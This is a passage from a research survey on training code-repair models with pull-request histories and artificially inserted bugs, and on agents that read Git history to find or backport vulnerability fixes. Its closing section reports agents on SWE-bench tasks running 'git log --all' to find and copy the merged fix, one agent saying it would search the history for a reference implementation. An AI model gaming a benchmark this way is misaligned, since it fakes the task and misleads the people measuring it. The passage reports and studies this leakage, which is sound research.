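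Training examples built from pull requests are long. Zhu and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 768 for CommitPackFT. A recipe that NVIDIA published in October 2026 uses about 256,000.

### From 16.4 million pull requests to 2 million

Zhu and colleagues call their dataset Clean-PR. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 GitHub repositories and threw out more than four fifths of them, for these reasons (many pull requests had several of the problems):

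| Problem | Share of all pull requests |
|---|---|
| No real change to source code in the 12 chosen languages | 38.1% |
| Signs that a bot made it | 25.1% |
| Nobody merged or approved it | 24.5% |
| Old file or diff missing | 13.7% |
| Converted edit failed the final check | 4.1% |

The final training set has 2.0 million pull requests and 17.7 billion tokens. It was drawn from 3.05 million pull requests by removing those that changed more than five source files, dropping others for length or format, and taking at most 2,000 from any one repository. Python accounts for 19% of the pull requests and C for only 3%.

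The filters also remove some security work. Zhu and colleagues discarded pull requests with "Qwiet", the name of a security scanner, in the description. They also discarded those with "bump" or "dependency" in the title, which would include updates that replace a vulnerable version of a library. They kept only changes to existing files, so a fix that added a test in a new file would also be excluded.

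Next, they converted the diffs. A standard diff gives line numbers, and a model that gets one of them wrong may produce a change that can't be applied. Clean-PR therefore uses search-and-replace edits, which find the right place by its text:

1. Apply the developer's diff to the old file to get the new one.
2. For each edit, find the smallest group of lines around it that occurs only once in the old file.
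3. Write those lines as the text to search for, and the developer's version as the replacement.
4. Apply the finished edits to the old file, and discard the pull request unless the result matches the new file exactly.

The invented fix to `parse_name` would become:

```text
SEARCH FOR
    return copy_bytes(m, r->name, len);

REPLACE WITH
    if (len > sizeof(r->name))
        return -1;
    return copy_bytes(m, r->name, len);
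```

One line is enough here because `return copy_bytes(m, r->name, len);` occurs only once in the file. The line above it, `size_t len = read_u16(m);`, would not work because `parse_note` contains it too.

Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting edits as verified, but the check only confirms that an edit reproduces the developer's change. It doesn't run the code, so a change that didn't fix the bug would still pass.

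Unlike StarCoder's format, a search-and-replace edit doesn't make the model copy out the bug in `parse_note`, although the faulty function still appears in the old file that comes before the edit.

### What Clean-PR added

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They mid-trained it on Clean-PR, then fine-tuned it on 75,082 examples built from other collections of GitHub repair tasks. Fine-tuning trained the model to follow a fixed routine of choosing files, finding the relevant functions and writing the edit. The main test used the same routine on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 that people had checked.

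| Mid-training | Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alibaba's instruction-tuned version) | No | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| None | Yes | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Pull requests prepared as for StarCoder 2 | Yes | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Clean-PR, Python only | Yes | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| Clean-PR, all languages | Yes | 24.3% | 30.6% |

The paper's headline gains of 13.6 points on Lite and 12.3 on Verified compare the last row with the first, so they combine the effects of mid-training and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone, shown in the second row, changed each score by less than one point. Adding mid-training before it raised each score by 13.0 points over fine-tuning alone.

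The table includes no model that had only mid-training, so it doesn't show whether that stage would have been enough by itself. The stages probably helped each other. When Zhu and colleagues added distracting code to the fine-tuning examples, the mid-trained model's Verified score rose from 27.4% to 30.6%.

Data preparation mattered a great deal. The StarCoder 2 version came from the same 16.4 million pull requests and was about the same size, but raised the Verified score by only 2.8 points. When the researchers changed one thing at a time in the Python data, using ordinary diffs lowered the Verified score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it to 25.7%.

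Mid-training on search-and-replace edits may have helped mainly by giving the model more training in the format used for fine-tuning and the test, rather than by teaching it about bugs. Without mid-training, 81.8% of the model's edits on Verified could be applied, compared with 95.2% after Clean-PR mid-training.

Still, some of the improvement carried over when Zhu and colleagues trained the models to work as agents in OpenHands, which has its own tools for editing files. Mid-training raised the Verified score there from 19.5% to 24.7%. This 5-point gain is probably a better guide to general repair skill than the 13-point gain with the matching routine.

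Memorized answers probably don't explain the model's results. The researchers excluded SWE-bench's repositories from the training data and searched for copies of their files elsewhere. They also sorted the test problems by similarity to the Python training examples. The model solved 25% of the most similar fifth and 31% of the least similar fifth.

### What three other recipes kept and discarded

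Three other teams have published recipes that use pull requests on a larger scale. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) responds directly to that work, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives NVIDIA's recipe. All three use only merged pull requests.

| Recipe | Data from pull requests and commits | Examples of what it discards |
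|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | About 70 billion tokens | Changes to code in languages other than Python; changes to more than three or five Python files |
| *daVinci-Dev* | 68.6 billion tokens | Pull requests made by bots; examples longer than 32,000 tokens |
| Singhal and colleagues | 233 billion tokens | Very small changes with no linked issue; generated code |

Kimi-Dev's mid-training used about 150 billion tokens, slightly less than half of them from real pull requests. About 50 billion tokens were pull requests formatted as a single final change, and 20 billion were pull requests formatted commit by commit. The rest came from 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and simulated agent work, used four times.

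For the final changes, Yang and colleagues masked the loss on the issue and the old code, so the model learned only to produce the answer. If the issue had a discussion, they put it at the start of the answer, before the edit. The model therefore had to predict what developers said about the bug from the issue and the old code, which may have helped it learn to diagnose bugs.

daVinci-Dev argues that training a model separately to find files and to edit them doesn't prepare it for work in which each step depends on the last. Each training example therefore contains the issue, then the full text of the files the developers changed, then the commits in order. A larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3, summarized each pull request and replaced terse commit messages such as "fix" with fuller ones. This could expose silent fixes. For example, given the diff for `parse_name`, Qwen3 might well replace "Tidy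 length handling" with a message about a missing bounds check.

NVIDIA's mixture is broader, with pull requests making up 40.8% of the training tokens and whole repositories and repeated pretraining data making up 20% each. Agent traces, which are records of agents working on tasks, make up 10%. Another 3% is what Singhal and colleagues call diff data, including the histories of individual files from 6,550 repositories. The model reads the first version of a file and each commit that changed it, then must write out the final version. These histories have a median of three commits and a maximum of 59.

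Singhal and colleagues masked the loss on commit hashes, authors, dates and diff headers, which are not useful for a model to reproduce. In the file histories, they kept the loss on commit messages. If each message comes before its diff, as in Git's log, the model has to predict the reason for a change from the code that preceded it. StarCoder's format also required this prediction.

NVIDIA's filters are a worse fit for security fixes because they remove any pull request that has no linked issue and changes three lines or fewer. The fix to `parse_name` adds two lines, so the filters would keep it only if it had a linked issue, and a developer who wants to keep a vulnerability quiet has good reason not to link one. Beale found a median of 7 lines for kernel fixes with a CVE, which suggests that most security fixes are long enough to be kept, but a good number probably aren't.

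For pull requests with a linked issue, a language model checks whether the change matches the issue and looks for faults, including partial fixes. Removing partial fixes makes sense for teaching repair, but they are among the best starting points for variant analysis because part of the bug remains.

### Merged changes as a reward

Researchers have also used the same data for reinforcement learning. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 write 16 answers to each issue and scored each answer by how closely its text matched the change the developers had merged. An identical change scored 1, a completely different one scored 0, and an answer in the wrong format scored −1. This method needs no working tests, so it can use projects that nobody has managed to build automatically. But it rewards similar text even when a different fix would be better. For the invented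 bug, a model could give `copy_bytes` the size of the destination and so repair `parse_note` as well, yet it would score lower than a model that reproduced the developer's two lines. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding fixes that passed the tests.

### How much of the repair skill came from history

Several of these studies trained a model with and without the extra history and then fine-tuned both versions in the same way. These are their scores on SWE-bench Verified:

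| Model and later fine-tuning | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 32B, fixed routine | 17.6% | 30.6% | 13.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 32B, few agent traces | 19.5% | 24.7% | 5.2 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 32B, 0.11 billion tokens of traces | 34.8% | 39.5% | 4.7 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 72B, 0.11 billion tokens of traces | 38.0% | 46.4% | 8.4 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 32B, 0.7 billion tokens of traces | 53.0% | 54.1% | 1.1 |
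| *daVinci-Dev*, 72B, 0.7 billion tokens of traces | 56.6% | 58.2% | 1.6 |
| Singhal and colleagues, 30B, 100 billion tokens, mostly traces | 59.7% | 60.5% | 0.8 |

In the daVinci-Dev experiments, mid-training on pull requests helped less when the later training was better. Replacing a small set of traces with a larger set of successful ones in the later training reduced the 72B model's mid-training gain from 8.4 points to 1.6. The remaining gain depended on the multi-language data. With mid-training on only the 41.9 billion tokens of Python pull requests, the model scored 56.5%, no better than without mid-training, even though every problem in the test is in Python.

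NVIDIA's figure covers all of its material except the agent traces, including repositories and build logs as well as pull requests. Adding the traces, a tenth of the mixture, raised the score by another 3.0 points, to 63.5%. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison only once and warn that differences of one or two points may be chance. On this evidence, the history could have added nothing to the final score.

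Other results are more favorable to the material without traces. Singhal and colleagues tried their models in six different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and this material raised the score in four of them, by up to 4.7 points. The daVinci-Dev team tested some models after mid-training, with no fine-tuning. The 72B model scored 47.1% after training on agent traces alone and 54.8% after training on traces and Python pull requests. The pull requests clearly helped here, perhaps because the traces covered far fewer projects.

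NVIDIA's diff data most clearly improved a narrower skill, reproducing the final version of a file after reading its entire Git history. Without diff data, the model reproduced only 1.3% of the files exactly. When diff data made up half of a short training run, it reproduced 29.8%. A model that can follow a file through dozens of changes may be better at using history in its context, but this test doesn't involve finding or fixing a bug.

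Kimi-Dev adds little to this comparison. Its score rose as mid-training grew from 50 billion to 150 billion tokens, but Yang and colleagues do not report a version trained on the real history without the synthetic data. The daVinci-Dev team estimates from a graph by Yang and colleagues that the mid-trained Kimi-Dev scored about 46% after the smaller set of traces, practically the same as the team's own model.

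In SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the right files, and it solved 5.4% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 34.8% after. Much of this gain may come from better formatting rather than better repairs, because only 12.2% of the earlier answers were in the required format, compared with 95.6% after training. With 20 attempts and a majority vote, the original model produced a well-formed answer 44.6% of the time and solved 16.6% of the problems. That is 37% of its well-formed answers, about the same as the 36% after training. The original model may have managed the format mainly on easier problems, so the training could still have improved its repairs, but it is hard to tell by how much.

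None of these experiments includes a version that replaces the pull requests with the same number of tokens of ordinary source files. The closest is Zhu and colleagues' comparison with StarCoder 2's method, which shows that the preparation of pull requests matters, but both methods use pull requests. Some of the gain could therefore come from training on more code, or on longer stretches of it, rather than from training on developers' changes.

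The other limit makes history look less useful than it may be. The versions trained "without" history had still been exposed to it, because their pretraining included a great deal of public code and their fine-tuning drew on models that had learned from such data. NVIDIA's traces came mostly from GLM-5.2. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an earlier model in that series, describes pretraining on new snapshots from the major code-hosting sites, and Singhal and colleagues report that its mid-training included 160 billion tokens built from about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. The daVinci-Dev traces came from another GLM model working on tasks made from real pull requests. A small gain therefore means that additional history helped little, but the models' existing skill may still owe a lot to earlier exposure.

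From the table, I estimate that extra training on real development history adds roughly 5 to 13 points for a model with little other repair training, and at most a point or two for a model that is later trained on many good agent traces.

### Bug fixes and vulnerabilities

None of the four mid-training recipes gives the share of its pull requests that fix bugs. Yang and colleagues mention bug fixes, feature requests and enhancements but give no proportions. A linked issue doesn't show that a pull request fixes a bug, because people also use issues to request features. The nearest figure is GPT-4's estimate that about 20% of the Python commits in CommitPackFT fix bugs, but Muennighoff and colleagues had selected those commits by their wording. For SWE-RL, by contrast, Wei and colleagues chose only pull requests whose issue asked for a bug fix.

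None of the five studies measured whether a model became better at finding vulnerabilities. They tested repair, programming exercises, mathematics, science questions, web search and work in a terminal. In SWE-bench, the model starts with an issue that describes what is wrong, but someone looking for an unknown vulnerability has no such report.

Some of the skills the models learned could still help with variant analysis, where the seed commit describes the problem. After mid-training on Clean-PR, Zhu and colleagues' model found the right files in 80.7% of the Verified problems, up from 74.3%, and the right lines in 52.2%, up from 46.6%. Kimi-Dev also learned to write tests that fail while a bug is present, much as Big Sleep had to produce a crash. Whether either skill carries over to unreported bugs is an open question.

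One part of the training might work against finding similar vulnerabilities. Wei and colleagues noticed in early experiments that a model trained only on the files a developer had changed would edit every file it saw, so they added related files that needed no change. Zhu and colleagues went further in their fine-tuning and searched for code that resembled the bug's location but that the developer had left alone, to teach the model not to edit it. This improved repair, but a variant of the bug that the developer overlooked also fits that description. Given an issue about long names, the method could easily pick `parse_note` and train the model to leave its bug in place.

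## Teaching repair with artificial bugs

The recipes in the previous section all used real changes by developers, but a model can also learn repair from bugs inserted on purpose. This method needs no commit history, because breaking working code creates a training pair, with the broken version as the input and the original as the answer. For example, someone with only the latest snapshot of the invented parser could delete the length check from `parse_name` to recreate the vulnerability.

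The VRepair experiments showed that training on randomly damaged code alone is a weak substitute for training on real fixes. Later researchers therefore tried to make artificial bugs harder or more realistic, often by training a model to produce them.

### One model hides bugs, another finds them

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, a system with rules for introducing four common mistakes into Python code: using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments, using the wrong operator (such as `<` for `>`) and using the wrong constant. A selector chooses which rule to apply and where, and a detector tries to find the resulting bug.

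1. The selector picks five changes to a function.
2. The detector trains on the five changed versions and the original. For each, it has to locate the bug and undo it, or answer that there is no bug.
3. The selector trains on the change that gave the detector the most trouble.

In symbols, if s is a function, r a change and r⁻¹ the edit that undoes it, the selector S and the detector D push the same loss L in opposite directions:

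max over S, min over D, of the average of L(D; r(s), r⁻¹)

The test used inserted bugs and 2,374 small bugs that developers had fixed in real Python packages. These are the shares of cases in which the better of two detector designs got both the place and the repair right:

| Training bugs | Inserted bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed set | 62.4% | 20.0% |
| Random, new ones throughout | 69.4% | 21.2% |
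| Chosen by the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% |
| Chosen by the selector, plus harmless rewrites of the code | 70.3% | 26.4% |

The detector learned from ordinary package code with inserted bugs and did not start from a pretrained language model. Its results are therefore some of the cleanest evidence that a model can learn to find and repair real bugs without any fix history.

The detector was still far from useful. When Allamanis and colleagues checked 1,000 of its warnings about popular packages, only 19 were real bugs. The selector had also learned to produce bugs that were hard to find but not especially realistic. Wrong constants made up 12.4% of the bugs it chose, compared with 3.7% of the real bugs used for comparison, and many of those constants were settings for which another value would have worked equally well.

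*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes the same gap in other detectors, which scored above 90% on inserted bugs while fewer than 10% of their warnings about real repositories were correct. Its remedy was to add a second stage of training on real bugs. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) found a mismatch in the other direction as well, with models tuned on real bugs doing worse on artificial bugs than models tuned on artificial ones.

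### Learning from a parser

Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, used real mistakes without the corresponding fixes. They collected 3 million short pieces of Python from GitHub, about 38,000 of which contained syntax errors, and trained a first "fixer" on randomly damaged code. They then repeated four steps:

1. Run the fixer on real broken code, and keep the answers that Python's parser accepts.
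2. Train a "breaker" on these pairs in reverse, from good code to bad.
3. Run the breaker on good code, and keep the results that the parser rejects.
4. Train the fixer on the pairs from steps 1 and 3.

After two rounds, the fixer repaired 90.5% of the broken code in the test, up from 62.0%. A version without the breaker reached 88.6%, so most of the gain came from training on code that people had broken. People's errors follow patterns that random damage lacks. In this collection, for instance, people left out a parenthesis about ten times as often inside nested expressions as elsewhere. On students' C programs that did not compile, the full method raised the score from 66.1% to 71.7%.

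A parser or compiler can only check whether code is well formed. Both versions of `parse_name` compile, so this loop would count the vulnerable one as good code.

### Breaking whole repositories

A project's tests can catch mistakes that a compiler accepts. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) inserted bugs into 128 Python repositories and kept those that made a previously passing test fail. Some bugs were made by applying rules, such as deleting a condition. For others, a language model modified a function, rewrote it from its description, or undid an old pull request. The researchers also combined several bugs into one task. They produced 50,137 bugs for a total of about $1,360.

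Another model wrote issue reports for the bugs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix them. Yang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 5,016 records of successful attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 33.4 percentage points to 40.2%. Although the bugs were artificial, Qwen was trained to imitate Claude, which had already learned to repair code from other data.

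To compare the kinds of bug, the researchers trained a smaller model on 507 successful records of each:

| Source of the bugs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Model undoes a real pull request | 9.2% ± 1.7 |
| Model rewrites a function | 8.8% ± 1.7 |
| Rules | 8.6% ± 1.8 |
| Model inserts a bug on request | 5.7% ± 1.5 |

Bugs based on history had no clear advantage over bugs that a simple program made without using history. However, the scores are low, and the undone pull requests only approximate real bugs because a model had to fit them into the current code.

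*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) created bugs only by rewriting code. It deleted the body of a function or class, had Qwen2.5-Coder write a new one, and kept the new version if a test failed. The resulting mistakes can be quite natural. In the Python library pydantic, for example, the model encoded data with a different standard function from the one the project used, and the slightly different output broke a test.

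### Equal numbers of real and artificial bugs

Pham and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of real and artificial bugs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 successful repair records, either from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bugs, or from their own artificial bugs. They could reproduce 317 of the bugs in BugsInPy, another collection of real Python bugs.

| Training | SWE-bench Lite | BugsInPy |
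|---|---|---|
| None | 11.00% | 11.67% |
| Real bugs | 11.33% | 19.56% |
| Artificial bugs | 11.67% | 17.67% |

It is hard to tell from the SWE-bench Lite scores which kind of bug is better for training, because neither helped much. On BugsInPy both helped a lot, and training on real bugs led to six more repairs than training on artificial ones. In a smaller experiment with 230 bugs of each kind and at most one record per bug, the artificial bugs did better on BugsInPy (19.24% against 16.09%) and worse on SWE-bench Lite (9.67% against 12.00%). The paper's headline result, that artificial data beat real data by 2.3 points, comes from comparing 9,459 artificial bugs with 2,438 real ones.

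Other comparisons are less evenly matched. Yang and colleagues' model, trained on about 500 records, scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about 8 points more than an earlier model trained on SWE-Gym, but the two models used different agent software. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) held the training method constant and found that training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, even though SWE-smith is much larger. Zhu and colleagues' 13-point gain from real pull requests is also inconclusive because it came from a different kind of training.

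Each real bug may therefore be somewhat more useful for training than an artificial one, but there is little evidence that the difference is large. Artificial bugs are much easier to produce in quantity.

### Size, spread and local knowledge

The average repair in SWE-Synth changes 5.7 lines in 1.06 files. In SWE-bench Verified, the average is 14.3 lines, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*. But not all artificial bugs are small. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, had a coding agent add a new feature to a repository and kept the result if it accidentally broke a test. They compared these accidents with other collections:

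| Bugs | Files changed, average | Length of change in tokens, average | Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, real | 1.2 | 394 | 70.8% |
| R2E-Gym, real commits undone | 2.6 | 353 | 63.5% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | 598 | 65.9% |
| Agent inserts a bug on purpose | 1.3 | 435 | 54.6% |
| Agent breaks something by accident | 4.2 | 4,376 | 41.4% |

The accidental bugs were about eleven times as long as the real ones, making them the least realistic in size. But they were more varied in type than SWE-smith's bugs, which were mostly errors in logic and conditions. Sonwane and colleagues report that training on accidental bugs gave a score 2 points higher than training on about twice as many deliberate ones.

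It isn't clear which property made the difference. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain it. Yang and colleagues trained models on sets of bugs at four levels of estimated difficulty, and the models scored between 10.8% and 13.6%, with no consistent trend.

Real bugs also often depend on how a particular project works. Someone who has never seen the project can notice a reversed comparison, but to spot the pydantic mistake they would have to know what output the project is supposed to produce. Training on many obvious errors would probably teach a model to notice odd-looking code more than to work out what the developers intended.

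Artificial bugs can still teach a model about a particular codebase, because the code around them is real. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 700 records of repairs to rule-generated bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. It solved 21.2% of later SymPy problems, compared with 13.6% for a model trained on the same number of records from 100 repositories. The test had only 22 problems, so this result is suggestive at best.

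### Models that make and solve their own bugs

In most of these repository datasets, the bugs stay the same while the model improves. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, instead had one model with 32 billion parameters make new bugs throughout its training:

1. As injector, the model explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, breaks the code, and weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal the bug.
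2. A program checks that the original tests detect the bug and that every changed file contributes to it.
3. As solver, the same model sees which test changes it has to reverse, and tries to repair the code.
4. Both roles earn rewards, which update the same weights.

The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that fix the bug. An invalid bug earns −1, and a bug that the solver always or never fixes earns −0.8. Any other bug earns 1 − 1.8s, so one that the solver fixes in a quarter of its attempts earns 0.55. A simpler reward that did not depend on s worked almost as well.

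The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection. It stayed ahead of the same model trained in the same repositories on issues and tests prepared by people. Self-play could keep producing new bugs in those repositories, so the two versions did not train on equal numbers of problems.

Results depended on how the model was told to make bugs. When simply asked to insert one, it ended up making trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code worked better. The best version also had it undo old changes it found in the Git log, so it drew on the project's history even though the method was designed to need little human data.

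Realism is a problem for self-play more generally. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that a model working on short Python programs kept improving on its own bugs while its early gains on human-written ones faded. To correct this, they mixed 900 reference bugs into the repair training and rewarded the generator for making similar ones. The average score was 7.0 points higher than with plain self-play, and 3.4 points higher on bugs that people had written or edited. Annotators had inserted or edited some of the reference bugs, and the rest were language models' failed attempts to write a program, so none came from commits.

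The solver also learns nothing from many self-made bugs, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same bug and needs some to succeed and others to fail. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined four attempts at each of 63 bugs. For 50 of the bugs, every attempt had the same result, nearly always failure. The researchers added a stronger model to demonstrate repairs. The trained model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for their rerun of plain self-play. They started from only 101 issues, but had trained the injector on examples built from resolved issues and developers' patches.

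In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), an agent designs new tasks from records of its earlier attempts. It scored 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 points above its starting model and 3.4 points above the method of Wei and colleagues with the same computing budget.

These self-play models, like the models in the pull-request experiments, were probably pretrained on data that included development history. Their results therefore show only that repair training after pretraining can work without real fixes.

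### The difficulty for filtering

If a developer removed bug-fix commits from a training corpus, artificial bugs could replace some of the lost repair practice. Some of these bugs would bring the removed material back in another form. For example, Chen and colleagues reversed 13,407 real fixes from 688 repositories to train a model to insert bugs. The model's output reflects what it learned from those fixes, but a filter that looks for commits would not catch it because it contains none.

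Bugs made without commit history raise a more basic problem, because training a model to detect inserted bugs also trains it to detect bugs in general. BugLab's detector gets only a function that may contain a bug, with no issue report or failing test, so its task is much like searching for an unknown vulnerability. One of SWE-smith's rules deletes conditions. A similar rule for C would turn the repaired `parse_name` back into the vulnerable version, and a model that learned to restore the check might then detect that `parse_note` lacks one.

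Two things could weaken this effect. SWE-smith and the self-play methods show the solver what is going wrong, so they give it less practice at looking for unreported bugs. BugLab's results suggest that repair is easier to teach than detection, since its best detector located 33.5% of the real bugs but chose the right repair for 72.0% when given the location. The tests also filter out any inserted bug they fail to detect. Without a test that sends an overlong name, the vulnerable `parse_name` would pass every test and never enter the training data. Many security bugs survive for years because no test catches them, so collections built this way probably contain few of them.

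None of these studies measured how well a model finds security vulnerabilities after training on artificial bugs. BugLab comes closest, but the 19 bugs it found were ordinary mistakes, mostly in tests, logging and error handling. It is therefore unknown whether training on artificial bugs would preserve a model's ability to repair code while leaving it worse at finding vulnerabilities, or would teach it both skills again.

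## Agents that consult a project's history on their own

Even a model trained only on artificial bugs could read real fixes while it works, if its copy of a repository includes the commit history. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had consulted the commit history of the PDF program Ghostscript without being told to, and had found a vulnerability that way.

### The Ghostscript bug

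Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave Claude a virtual machine with the latest versions of open-source projects, along with ordinary command-line utilities, debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no special instructions for using these tools. They focused on memory bugs because a crash is fairly easy to confirm.

Claude first tried fuzzing Ghostscript, then reading the code, and neither produced anything significant. It then changed its approach:

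1. It read the Git history and quickly found a commit that was relevant to security.
2. It read the code to understand what the commit had changed.
3. It looked for other places that called the same function and might lack the same protection.
4. It wrote a file that made Ghostscript crash.

The same steps would lead from the fix in `parse_name` to the bug in `parse_note`.

In 2024, the Big Sleep team chose the commits for its agent, and the SQLite bug the agent found was only loosely related to the one in its prompt. In the Ghostscript case, Claude chose its own seed commit and found a much closer variant, which is better evidence that an old fix can lead an agent to an unfixed bug. The case also offers an informal comparison, because the same model had already failed twice on the same code without the history. But Claude had also spent more time on the program by its third attempt, and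 Carlini and colleagues don't report how often it read a project's history and found nothing.

They had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities by then, but they don't say how many began with a past fix. Of the three they describe, only the Ghostscript bug began that way. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, Claude searched for function calls that often cause trouble and found several uses of `strcat`, which appends one piece of text to another without checking that the result fits. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it noticed an assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. The compression method occasionally adds a special code to its output, so Claude could construct an image that grew when compressed and overflowed the buffer. Finding this bug required understanding the algorithm, and they mention no old commits in describing it.

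### What the three projects did about it

Two weeks later, Malcolm (2026) posted what appeared to be the fix commits for all three bugs to a public security mailing list, in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*. None of the bugs seemed to have a CVE. The CGIF fix was in version 0.5.1, but Ghostscript and OpenSC had not yet released theirs.

For Ghostscript, this meant that anyone could read the fix while the latest release, from September 2025, still had the bug. The commit referred to a private bug report, but the diff was public. Ghostscript's developers have since released newer versions, and the highlights of 10.07.1 mention "a number of potential security issues" without naming them.

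Schwartz (2026) replied to Malcolm by quoting the OpenSC pull request's description of `strcat` as "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". He concluded that the developers considered the change pointless and made it only to stop the reports. That is his interpretation of a short comment, and Anthropic says it validated every bug before reporting it. Still, a fix doesn't prove that a project's developers agreed the bug was serious.

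### Moving a fix to an older version

Developers usually fix a bug in the newest version of a program first. They then have to adapt the fix to older versions that people still use, which is called backporting. The older versions have the same bug, but their functions may have different names or be in different files.

*PortGPT* (2025) describes an agent that uses Git history to backport patches, which means adapting a fix from a newer version of a project to an older one. One of its tools lists the commits that changed the relevant lines after the two versions diverged. Another finds code that moved by comparing the lines a commit added with the lines it deleted elsewhere.

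The researchers illustrate this with CVE-2022-32250, a bug in the Linux kernel's network filtering that let the kernel keep using memory it had already released. Part of the fix changed a function named `nft_set_elem_expr_alloc`, which the older kernel didn't have. The history showed which commit had introduced the function, and the second tool traced its code to ten lines in another file, where the agent could then make the change. The history also showed that the variable `expr_info` in the new version was called `info` in the old one.

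PortGPT, using GPT-4o, backported 89.15% of 1,815 patches from earlier studies. About three quarters of those needed no change to the code and at most had to be applied at a new location. PortGPT backported 62.33% of 146 harder patches.

The researchers also tested the agent on the harder patches without the two history tools, and the score fell from 91 patches to 80 (54.79%). Nine of the eleven lost patches needed structural changes. The agent could still look at both versions of the code, so the drop is a fairly direct measure of what the history added.

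The researchers also tried PortGPT outside the test, on 18 fixes that were newer than GPT-4o's training data and had failed to apply to version 6.1 of the kernel. It adapted nine, and the kernel's maintainers accepted all nine.

*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently compared five tools and found PortGPT among the stronger ones. The best success rate of any tool was 85.2% for patches that needed no adaptation and 24.0% for those that needed structural changes. However, comparing patches with the developers' versions can count good alternatives as failures. PortGPT succeeded in 80% of the 45 cases where Yang and colleagues could run tests and attacks.

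### Learning from old kernel reviews

Public emails about the Linux kernel preserve many of the fixes that reviewers rejected. In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai and Zhang (2026) recovered the email discussions for about 5,000 of 6,946 fixed bugs reported by syzbot, Google's fuzzing service for the kernel. One two-line filesystem fix took five versions, 32 review messages and 1,166 days. Only 3.1% of the fixes they could analyse were in the function where the crash occurred.

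The PatchAdvisor system uses these records in two ways. It keeps a searchable memory of past bugs with their fixes, common repair strategies for each type of bug, and typical objections from reviewers, and it retrieves similar cases when given a new crash report. A small model, fine-tuned on bugs that had gone through several versions, then writes advice on the likely cause, the kind of fix needed, and the mistakes to avoid. The advice contains no code. Claude writes the patch and tries again if it doesn't compile.

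On 100 later cases, the memory improved predictions of what reviewers would object to, with F1 rising from 0.271 to 0.330. Bai and Zhang then tried the whole system on six recent bugs:

| Information given to Claude | Bugs fixed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Crash report and the first proposed patch | 1 |
| The same, plus the memory | 4 |
| Memory and advice from either small model before fine-tuning | 4 |
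| Memory and advice from fine-tuned Gemma | 5 |
| Memory and advice from fine-tuned Llama | 3 |

Most of the gain came from history that Claude read in its context. Fine-tuning on the same kind of history helped one small model and hurt the other. Six bugs are too few to conclude much more, and Bai and Zhang call the system a proof of concept. The bugs may also have been relatively easy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on kernel bugs, reports that models repaired at most 6% of 80 hard kernel crashes, and no more than two of the crashes when told which function to edit.

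All six bugs already had public fixes. Bai and Zhang told Claude not to look at kernel commits, the mailing lists or syzbot's website, but an instruction doesn't prevent an agent from looking.

### When the log contains the answer

According to Epoch AI, each SWE-bench Verified task is supposed to give a model only the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. The benchmark's developers had restored the files to their earlier state, but doing this in Git doesn't delete the later commits, and the code meant to hide them didn't work. In some tasks, an agent could run `git log --all`, find the commit that fixed the bug, and copy the fix. After this came to light in 2025, the developers removed the later history.

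Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same problem in SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual, where the labels that mark released versions could still lead to the answer. In one example, an agent said it would search for "related changes in the git history that might give us a reference implementation".

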